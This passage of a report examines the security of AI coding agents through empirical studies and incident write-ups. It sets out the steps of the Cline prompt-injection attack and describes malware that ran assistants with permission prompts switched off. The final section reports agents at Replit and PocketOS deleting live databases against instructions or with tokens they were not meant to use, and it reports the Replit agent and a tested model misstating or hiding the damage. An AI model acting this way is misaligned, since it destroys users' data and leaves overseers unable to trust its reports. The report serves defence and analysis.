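Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies counted different things. The 1.3% is a share of pull requests, whereas Singla and colleagues counted every package separately and included updates and removals. A few pull requests that set up new projects can also add many packages at once. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, an average of about six each.

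The difference in units does not fully explain the gap between the two studies. Additions made up 45% of the agents' changes in the first study, or roughly 24,000, which is eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang counted. Twist and Zhang covered four languages instead of the first study's seven package ecosystems, but they still examined 80% of the agents' pull requests.

Their count for JavaScript and TypeScript looks especially low. Only 9 of 7,480 pull requests added a package, and those 9 added 95 packages in total. Their program may have recognised packages in new project files but missed single lines added to existing files. Singla and colleagues' program may also have counted too much. Their study is therefore better evidence of how agents' choices compare with people's than of how often agents make them.

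Twist and Zhang found that 75% of the added dependencies specified a version. This makes a project more predictable, but the specified version may be vulnerable. They also found that agents mostly added tools for testing and development, which they consider a security-conscious pattern. This is true for the finished product, which usually does not include such tools, but less so for the developer, because a malicious testing tool still runs on the developer's laptop and in the build pipeline.

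### Who reviews agents' pull requests

An agent's pull request affects a project's users only after someone merges it, so review is the main human check at L4. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied how maintainers treat security work by agents, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. They searched the same 33,596 pull requests for security terms, read the 2,598 results and kept 1,293.

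Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests that they closed, compared with 77.3% of the others. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for the security-related ones and less than seven minutes for the rest.

Most of the difference in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests disappears among pull requests of similar size, as roughly measured by description length. Maintainers merged about 85% of both kinds when the descriptions were short or medium. In the third with the longest descriptions, they merged 53.4% of the security-related pull requests and 60.2% of the others.

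In the same projects, 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests were merged, compared with 61.5% of the agents'. Siddiq and colleagues take this gap as a sign of extra scrutiny, but the comparison does not adjust for pull request size. Merge rates also do not show how often the code was insecure, since maintainers reject changes for many reasons.

The dataset is unbalanced, which also affects the two dependency studies. Its pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, before the current models. Codex wrote 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459, although Claude Code led JetBrains' 2026 survey. One project supplied 8,913, more than a quarter of the total.

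*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined the weaknesses that such pull requests introduce. Recurring weaknesses included injection flaws, inefficient text-matching rules that can slow a program down, and path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. An agent can therefore add one flaw while trying to fix another. Rabbi and colleagues identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000, about half as many as Siddiq and colleagues found in a pool of about the same size. The count depends heavily on how "security-related" is defined.

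A code change can affect security even if it doesn't look like security work. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from two datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and the files that control how it is built or deployed, which could expose the build pipeline's credentials. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of these pull requests were merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes.

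The odds that a person reviewed a change were also 63.7% lower for agents than for people when neither had permission to change the project directly. Odds are the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed changes, and the review rate falls by a smaller percentage. For example, if maintainers reviewed 70% of people's changes, they would review about 46% of comparable changes by agents.

A maintainer can read and merge a change without leaving a comment, so a missing review record does not prove that nobody read it. Soualhi and Suleiman also had to drop 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests from one of the two datasets because it lacked their lists of changed files. GitHub does not supply these lists for very large changes.

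### An audit of 200 applications

In "vibe coding", people build software mainly by telling an agent what they want, and may never read the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) looked for vulnerabilities in applications built this way.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept a project only if an agent had made the first commit (a recorded change) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, almost all of them web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were running on the public internet, and they audited a random sample of 200.

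Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried a harmless test on the live site. Two of the researchers then inspected the remaining cases separately and kept only those both considered exploitable. These checks eliminated 44% of the candidates, leaving 1,186 vulnerabilities.

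Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median number of vulnerabilities among those 182 was six. Deng and colleagues rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Broken access control, which lets users see or do things they should not, affected 64% of the applications, injection flaws 54%, and faulty checks of users' identity 51.5%.

The researchers also read the code and its history to work out how each vulnerability arose.

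| Cause | Share of vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge, on the part of the agent or the user | 63.4% | An instruction file told the agent to protect an access key with a simple letter-shifting cipher, and the agent did so |
| Priority for quick results | 23.1% | To get around a login error, an agent added a second login with a password written into the code |
| Forgotten requirements | 13.5% | An agent left the password check for later and never added it, so the live application logged users in without one |

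These causes are the researchers' interpretation, but the examples show why testing each function separately may not be enough. In another application, an agent added an access check for new functions but left 11 older ones unprotected, which made the application vulnerable even though the new code was sound by itself.

The audit is strong evidence that these applications were insecure, partly because the researchers tested the vulnerabilities on live sites. Two outside experts audited 20 of the applications to check for missed flaws and found no new ones. But Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable applications written by people, so the result does not show that AI made them less secure. Their selection also favours projects in which people did little of the work and leaves out private code.

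The 91% is a share of whole applications, and rates per file are much lower. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe studied 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub and found detectable weaknesses in 12.1%, a figure that may cover only Python, the language with the highest rates. The two results are compatible because an application has many files, any of which can contain a vulnerability. The median application collected by Deng and colleagues had 100 files. If 2.4% of files contained a vulnerability, independently of one another, 91% of 100-file applications would have at least one.

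### CVEs traced to AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. Its scan of 46,831 security advisories found 78 such CVEs from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the system attributes a vulnerability to AI. The system starts from the commit that fixed the vulnerability and uses Git's history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then looks for an AI tool's signature in that earlier commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Finally, a language model assesses whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

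Dividing 78 by 46,831 (0.2%) does not give the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI, because only 24% of the advisories had a fix from which the search could start and many AI-written changes carry no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories. The researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI had been removed from its code.

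Individual cases can also be attributed incorrectly. Git's history shows who last changed a line, but that may have been an agent tidying up code that a person wrote. A signature shows that an agent took part in a commit, but the developer may have written the faulty line.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The count could have risen even if AI-written code did not become less secure, because developers may have used agents more, more agents may have signed their work, or researchers may have looked harder at popular AI-written projects. The figures predate the growth in agents' share of GitHub pull requests between March and September 2026.

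Signatures, the marks that identify commits as AI-written, are a problem for nearly all of these studies. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written C and C++ functions, comes from a search of about 321,000 commits, of which 2.2% carried a recognisable mark. The true share of AI-written commits is unknown. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that AI-written and human-written code are often mixed together and that developers do not always disclose their use of AI.

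Missing signatures can distort comparisons as well as counts. If some of the "human" pull requests in the study of dependencies contained unlabelled work by agents, the two groups would look more alike than they are. Agents that sign their work may also differ from those that do not, for example because their users supervise them differently, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

### Settings and extensions in public projects

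The security of a project that uses agents also depends on what those agents load. In September 2026, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues scanned agent configurations in 3,171 public repositories (*Scanning the Harness*, 2026). Of these, 2,660 were working setups with at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers. The other 511 were collections of at least five skills for others to use.

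The researchers, most of whom work for the software company Red Hat, looked for three kinds of security exposure:

- An unpinned MCP server has no fixed package version, so the same configuration can start different code after the publisher releases an update. This affected 260 setups (9.8%), or 24.5% of those that configured any MCP servers.
- A broad execution grant lets an agent run a whole class of commands, such as any Python program, without asking. This affected 67 setups (2.5%).
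- A skill with broad preapproval gives the agent similar freedom while it is using that skill. This affected 101 setups (3.8%) and 19 collections (3.7%).

At least one of these exposures appeared in 409 setups (15.4%). The exposures are not themselves attacks, and broad permissions may be sensible in a sandbox without valuable credentials. Kapner and colleagues examined the files without running the agents, so they do not know how many of these settings were dangerous in practice.

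The sample is not representative either. The researchers found repositories through topic labels, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent tools. They also excluded projects with only an instruction file.

The scanner initially misread one permission setting. It treated approval of the file-search command "find" as permission to run anything, because "find" can start other programs. But Claude Code asks before "find" does so, even if the user has approved the command in general. A second program, written to check the scanner, made the same mistake. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

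### Why scans of public skills disagree

Anyone who installs a skill from a marketplace relies on its publisher, so researchers have also tried to measure how many public skills are dangerous. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness, possibly accidental, that someone could exploit, while a malicious skill is one whose publisher intended harm. Vulnerable skills can far outnumber malicious ones, and a headline about "dangerous skills" may refer to either.

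The distinction is hard to automate because harmless and malicious skills can do similar things. One of Kapner and colleagues' experimental rules flagged components that might read a credential and send it over the network. It matched six repositories, but none contained the suspected theft. Five used a key normally, with the service that had issued it, and the sixth only counted tokens.

The choice of rules can change the result as much as the choice of skills. Kapner and colleagues' scanner flagged 25.5% of the setups with all 31 of its rules. For the same repositories, the figure was 15.4% when only the three kinds of security exposure were counted, after correction and review. Security companies that sell scanners have a commercial reason to prefer broad rules, and their customers may also want a tool that reports anything suspicious. Academic researchers who want to estimate how common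 a problem is have more reason to remove false alarms, but they must also decide which findings count.

False alarms matter especially when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner detects 90 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 585 skills, of which 495 are harmless. A report based on the raw output would put the share of malicious skills at almost 6% instead of 1%. The poisoned-skill experiment described earlier does not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary skills, so it cannot show how serious this problem is.

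Checking a sample by hand can show how often a scanner is wrong. Kapner and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues that analysed 31,132 skills with static checks and a language model. Liu and colleagues also labelled 200 skills by hand to measure how many of the tool's warnings were correct and how many problems it missed. Kapner and colleagues checked their scanner's findings but not the repositories it had passed, so they cannot say how much it missed.

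People may also disagree with the automated labels. In Kapner and colleagues' review, one researcher's judgments matched the final labels in 93.3% of all cases but in only 70.7% of those difficult enough to need a language model.

Rates can also differ because the scans cover different marketplaces at different times. Some marketplaces may remove malicious skills faster than others, and a scan made before a clean-up will find more of them. A scan can count copies of one skill once or hundreds of times. Few of these rates are weighted by installations, so most count a malicious skill that nobody has downloaded the same as one installed on thousands of laptops.

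## Incidents in which attackers used coding tools

Scans of public projects find dangerous settings and extensions but cannot show whether an attacker ever used one. The main evidence of that is incident reports, usually from the company whose product the attacker abused, the researcher who found the problem, or a security firm.

In real incidents, attackers have tampered with a coding tool before developers installed it, written malware that uses assistants already on the victim's machine, and poisoned software that AI tools depend on. A language model followed the attacker's instructions in some of these cases, but other attacks would have been no harder if the product had contained no AI.

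### A destructive prompt in the Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In July 2025, an attacker added code to its extension for Visual Studio Code, and Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions in the extension's build configuration.

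The new code contained a prompt that told Q to wipe the user's files and disrupt their AWS infrastructure. According to Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, the altered extension passed Amazon's verification and stayed available for two days. The code ran whenever a developer launched the extension, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a syntax error kept it from calling Q's command-line tool, so the prompt never reached the assistant. Amazon replaced the extension with version 1.85.0 and told Lazzaro that the attack had affected no customer resources.

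The attacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" rather than do damage. The syntax error protected customers, whether or not it was deliberate. Amazon's verification had already let the code through, and the model had no opportunity to refuse.

### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or as a command-line version on npm. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised release of the command-line version. The attack closely resembles the hypothetical one used earlier to compare taxonomies, in which a stranger's bug report leads an agent to install a malicious package. The main difference is that Cline's agent ran on a build server instead of a maintainer's laptop.

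Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) dates the weakness to 21 December 2025, when the maintainers automated the first response to bug reports. From then on, anyone with a GitHub account could open a report and so start Claude on a build server, where it could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how a stranger could get from there to the credentials that Cline uses to publish its software. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes these steps:

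1. The attacker opens a bug report with a title that tells the model to install a helper package before continuing.
2. Claude installs the package, and its installation script runs the attacker's code on the build server.
3. The code floods the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later builds, until GitHub discards the legitimate entries. The code then puts altered files in their place.
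4. The pipeline that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files, which send its publishing credentials to the attacker.

The maintainers had restricted the first server's GitHub token to reading the code and writing to bug reports. This precaution failed because the server shared its cache with the pipeline that published releases. The credentials for publishing the test version also worked for the regular one, because the editor marketplaces issue credentials for a publisher rather than a single extension, and on npm both versions belonged to the same package.

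The server ran Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted a single strong attack about 95% of the time in Gray Swan's tests. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time. One likely reason is that the pipeline inserted the report's title directly into the prompt containing the maintainers' instructions. Training a model to trust its user more than outside text offers little protection if the harness presents that text as part of the user's request.

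Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline by email and direct message until 7 February, without success. By then, someone had already attacked the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses archived GitHub activity to reconstruct how an unknown user opened a malicious bug report on 28 January, closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The original title resembled those in Khan's experiments, which anyone could see in a public copy of the project. Khan also found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February.

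Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. Cline then began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked, and Khan forwarded the warning. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens. It had relied on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

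At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change besides the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. There were roughly 4,000 downloads in between, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*.

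Cline reports that the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data. Bargury considers the evidence consistent with a demonstration by a bug hunter, partly because the same GitHub account had tested a similar weakness at another company, New Relic, a day earlier. This is plausible but not certain. Khan only presumes that the person who published the release had also exploited the bug reports.

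Bargury also objects to Cline's low severity rating for the incident. Whoever held the token could have published anything, but chose a harmless payload. The rating does fit what users experienced, since they received an unwanted program and no malware. Khan had warned that an attacker could reach millions of developers through Cline's editor extensions. Cline found no unauthorised releases of the extensions, and it had correctly replaced their tokens on 9 February.

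Cline has since removed the AI-based handling of bug reports and stopped using caches in pipelines that hold publishing credentials. It no longer keeps a permanent npm token, and each release now carries a signed record of the pipeline that built it. Version 2.3.0 had no such record, which StepSecurity, a security vendor, lists among its warning signs. Cline also now tests whether revoked credentials still work, a simple step that would have prevented the February release.

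### Cursor: from a supplier's stolen key to a false extension

The October 2026 attack on Cursor's extension marketplace began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which trained and ran models for Cursor. An attacker obtained the key after Fireworks exposed it, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November. Fireworks suffered two breaches that month, and its investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that attacks for money, Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

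The key gave read-only access to data that Cursor shared with Fireworks, including traces, which are records of coding agents' sessions. Most of the traces were from 2025, and all came from sessions in which the user had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was permitted to train models on them. Cursor had failed to remove credentials from a small number of these traces. An agent that reads a file containing a password may leave the password in the session record, so its system access can create risks long after the session ends.

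With those credentials, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor used. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support data, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, and the company began revoking credentials and shutting down services. But the attacker still had a credential for the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions to its users.

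On 29 October, the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache, where they were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The copies used the genuine extension's identifier, so a developer who checked the publisher's name would have noticed nothing wrong.

Cursor takes its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX, but the attacker altered Cursor's own copies after they had left the registry. A year earlier, the Eclipse Foundation, which operates the registry, had announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that it would scan extensions for malicious code at publication. This scanning could not have caught the attack, because the registry never held the altered copies.

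According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the false extension sent the attacker the machine's name, the user's name and Git email address, and the names of environment variables, which are settings that often hold access keys. It tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login, switch on the remote login service and open a connection back to the attacker. It also installed background scripts that retried the connection about once a minute and kept running even if the user removed the extension.

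Remote login failed on most machines because switching it on requires administrator rights, which the extension normally did not have, and because the malicious code contained errors. Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to those machines. The lack of administrator rights would not have protected developers who had already switched on remote login. Cursor advised everyone affected to change any credentials accessible from their machines.

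*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two outside research groups, Phorion and OpenSourceMalware, examined the extension and found the same attempt to open remote access, which supports the technical part of this account. Microsoft said that neither its marketplace nor Anthropic's npm package had carried the malicious version, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

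Cursor removed the false extension, rebuilt the marketplace and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. It last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt. At most 5,000 users could have received the false extension, but there is stronger evidence that data was stolen than that their machines were harmed. Cursor says that under 0.05% of users, or fewer than 500 per million, had traces exposed, and that under 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

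### Malware that uses the victim's own assistant

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. An installation script searched the developer's machine for credentials. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found any of them, it started them with permission prompts switched off and instructed them to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded the stolen material to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, where other criminals could find it. The malicious versions were gone from npm within hours.

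The attackers had stolen the project's publishing token through a build pipeline in which a shell ran part of a pull request's title as a command. Cline's mistake was almost the same, except that a language model, rather than a shell, acted on the text.

The assistants made the file search more flexible because the attackers could describe what they wanted instead of programming every pattern. A conventional program can also search a disk for keys, so the theft did not require an assistant. The attacker's script was already running with the developer's permissions when it called one.

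A criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, uses coding assistants to keep its malware running. Techzine reports that the group has been compromising packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub since March 2026. Google's threat researchers described the group's methods that September, and *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises their findings. The group's malware, Dustmaker, steals credentials and hides files in the project directories that coding assistants use.

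These directories, which include .claude and .cursor, are a good hiding place because developers are used to seeing files there that they did not write. Assistants and editors also load some of those files automatically. Channel Insider adds that Dustmaker plants configurations that make the tools run malicious setup commands. Removing the infected package may not be enough, because reopening the project could restart the malware.

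Google Cloud divides the project files that attackers can abuse into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. A file that executes contains settings that cause an editor or harness to run a command, possibly without the model processing it. A file that instructs contains text, so it works only if the model follows it.

Dustmaker also takes short-lived tokens from the memory of GitHub's build servers. UNC6780 can use them to publish infected packages with valid signed records of their origin, and these packages can pass the automated trust checks that coding agents use. Cline's new safeguard is therefore limited. A signed record identifies the pipeline that produced a package, so it can reveal that somebody published the package by hand with a stolen token, but it cannot prove that the pipeline was free of malware.

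According to SiliconANGLE, the group has also published infected copies of MCP servers and added malicious code to GitHub repositories that assistants download. It collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google's researchers expect imitators, partly because the malware's source code is now public.

Google also suggests that AI assistants have made such campaigns easier by speeding up development, which has "likely" reduced the scrutiny of packages. The experiments on package choice make this plausible, but the growth of supply-chain attacks could have other causes. For example, attackers may have found that credentials stolen from one project help them compromise the next.

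### Poisoned components and attackers' own agents

In March 2026, the group UNC6780 poisoned LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs use models from many companies. Hive Security (2026) lists it as one of four targets that the group backdoored within eight days, stealing cloud credentials and keys for AI services. The others were the security scanner Trivy, the security company Checkmarx and the communications company Telnyx.

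A gateway is valuable to a thief because it often holds keys for several model providers. It can also reach developers who have never heard of it, as a dependency of an agent or MCP server. But the targets also included security scanners, which suggests that AI was only part of the attraction. Scanners usually have no model for an attacker to manipulate, but they run in build pipelines, close to valuable credentials.

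Lazzaro reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw several groups exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, that let them run code without logging in. They used it to obtain credentials and install malware. As with LiteLLM, the attackers did not need to influence a model's decisions.

Criminals also use coding agents, including against victims who don't use coding assistants themselves. Coker describes a group that broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used a coding chatbot to build a system of several agents there. The group planned, built and carried out a campaign to steal credentials in less than six hours. Techzine reports that the campaign took thousands of credentials from third parties and that its agents followed prepared instruction files, including one called AGENTS.md. Developers use the same kind of file to give their own agents instructions,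 such as how to run tests.

### Which attacks depended on a model

A model that never obeyed hostile text from outside sources would have prevented few of these attacks.

| Incident | Role of the AI product | Would such a model have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Carried the malicious code, which tried to send the assistant a destructive prompt | Not reliably, because the prompt would have looked like a user's request |
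| Nx, August 2025 | Searched for files on behalf of malware | No, because the malware was already running and could search by itself |
| Cline, January and February 2026 | A model obeyed a bug report, and attackers later altered the agent's npm package | Yes, at the first step, if it had recognised the title as outside text |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Carried malware | No |
| UNC6780's project files, 2026 | Loaded planted settings and ran commands | Only where the file relied on the model to follow instructions |
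| False Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Lent its name to malware | No |

Cline is the clearest case of prompt injection. In the Nx attack, the assistants also did what the attacker wanted, but the request came from a program running under the developer's account, and they had no obvious way to tell that the developer had not sent it. Refusing all requests to search for secrets might have helped, but a developer may have good reasons to make one, such as checking a project for exposed passwords.

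Most of these attacks involved stolen or poorly controlled credentials. Amazon's token had the wrong permissions, Cline's remained active after the company thought it had revoked it, and Cursor's agent traces contained credentials that should have been removed. These problems are old, but the traces show that coding agents can also copy secrets to unexpected places.

The table covers attacks on products and packages that people use. It leaves out disclosed flaws with no known exploitation, although several of them would have let a planted instruction or setting do as much damage.

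### Exposure, infection and harm

The largest number in an incident report usually measures exposure, meaning how many people could have received the malicious software. Fewer will have installed it, and it may have failed to run for some of them. Only some successful infections lead to confirmed harm, such as theft.

Cursor first stated in a notice that at most 5,000 users "were affected". Two weeks later, it wrote that at most 5,000 had requested certain versions of the extension and "potentially received" the malicious one. The number is therefore an upper limit on downloads, not a count of infected machines.

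The number of downloads can far exceed the number of known victims. Snyk, a security vendor, describes a fake programming extension that a developer installed in Cursor. Open VSX reported more than 50,000 downloads before removing it, but Snyk knew of only one victim, who lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency. There may have been more victims, since others may not have noticed a theft or traced it to the extension, but the download count does not show how many.

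### Whose account to believe

The affected company has the best evidence, because it can examine its own logs and compare its releases with the original code. But it also has reason to play down the damage, and its first statement may be wrong. A surviving copy of the original AWS bulletin on Amazon Q describes an attempted code change that had not affected end users. OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* reproduces the revised text, which states that the malicious code "was distributed with the extension" but failed because of a syntax error.

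Early statements about the other two tools also needed correction. Cline told Khan that it had revoked every old token, although one still worked. Cursor first named a single malicious version of the Claude Code extension and reported no evidence that others were affected, but later named two. These errors don't imply dishonesty, since the companies were still investigating, but a report's latest version is more reliable than its first. Admissions that embarrass a company, such as Cline's explanation of the wrong token, are also more credible than its reassurances.

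Security firms such as Snyk, StepSecurity and CrowdStrike have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection. Their technical findings are often reliable because other researchers can examine the same malware, as happened with the false Claude Code extension. Claims about the size of a threat or the identity of an attacker are harder to check. Bargury expresses high confidence that an unknown bug hunter attacked Cline, but the evidence is the account's other activities and similarities between attacks, not the identity of the person behind the account.

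Google is also a security vendor, although it has unusually good sources. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google subsidiary Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on the group's own research. These sources can reveal attacks that no victim has made public, but they over-represent attacks on Mandiant's clients and attackers who use Gemini.

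The language of Google's reports has become steadily more dramatic. The November 2025 edition described a "new operational phase" in the abuse of AI, the May 2026 edition described "industrial-scale application", and according to the title of the November 2026 edition, agentic threats have crossed "a significant threshold". These phrases may be accurate, but readers cannot compare them over time as they could counts. Some of the activity also fails. According to SiliconANGLE, one group in the September 2026 edition was still trying to build its automated attack system when Google disabled the resources it was using.

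### Attacks that nobody reports

Attacks that are easy to notice are overrepresented in public reports. The person who attacked Amazon Q reportedly wanted publicity, and the false Cline release installed a conspicuous program that users had not requested. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could have used the same access to steal a few credentials. Intrusions can also go unnoticed for days. According to Cline's timeline, the malicious bug report appeared on 28 January, but the company did not act until Khan went public 12 days later. Khan had already seen signs of trouble in Cline's builds before going public.

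Victims may also fail to connect a theft to its cause. If a criminal buys a stolen key from UNC6780 and uses it months later, the owner may see only an unexplained bill or login and never suspect the assistant's project directory, where the malware hid. Incident reports, like vulnerability databases, therefore cannot show how often attacks occur.

In December 2025, Lazzaro wrote that no breach of AI coding tools had yet caused a wide-scale attack. UNC6780's campaigns have since compromised many open-source packages, but the known damage from tampering with the coding tools themselves remains limited. The tools' defences are only part of the reason. The prompt in Amazon Q failed because of a syntax error, the unauthorised Cline release contained a harmless program because its publisher chose one, and the false Claude Code extension was hampered by its own errors and a lack of administrator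 rights. A more careful or more malicious attacker with the same access could have done far more damage.

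## Incidents in which an assistant caused damage without an attacker

The access that makes a coding agent useful also lets it destroy data by mistake. In the cases below, a developer gave the agent an ordinary task, and the agent deleted something important while doing it. Nobody had planted malware or hostile text.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service where people build and run applications by giving instructions to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an application there and posting about it on social media. According to The Stack, the agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

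The agent worked on the development version of the application but could also change the live database. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since Replit was still developing a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission. It also wrongly said that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reverses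 database changes. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to hide the damage.

The agent's mention of panic is weak evidence of why it acted, as are other explanations that models give of their own behaviour. Models also often fail to mention the damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed public incidents as experiments. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them.

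Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The Stack described the application as a quickly built pet project and pointed out that Lemkin had not published the full sequence of prompts and events.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a shared database could explain such a loss. In their reconstruction, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's automated tests use the live database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs them to check its fix erases 1,206 records. In a control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

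The shared database was therefore enough to cause the loss. But the researchers had to fill in details missing from the public accounts, so the original agent may have deleted the data in another way. The freeze also had some use. When the researchers ran the same test three times each in the actual Codex and Claude Code products, both agents asked for permission and no records were lost.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

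On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

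The agent found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. The agent deleted the volume that held the live data, along with the backups attached to it, in a single request that took nine seconds.

The agent later quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The rule's literal wording did not cover storage volumes, although the agent treated the deletion as a worse violation in its explanation. A token that could manage only web addresses would have prevented the deletion however the agent interpreted the rule.

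The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that could not see their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct the missing reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events but adds that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and Crane could not see them. The two accounts differ about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token had full access. Railway says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that its design made it easy to create one with too much access.

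Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, a service that AWS customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. In this case, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

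Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as a brief interruption of one service in one of its 39 regions. In its published statement, Amazon does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

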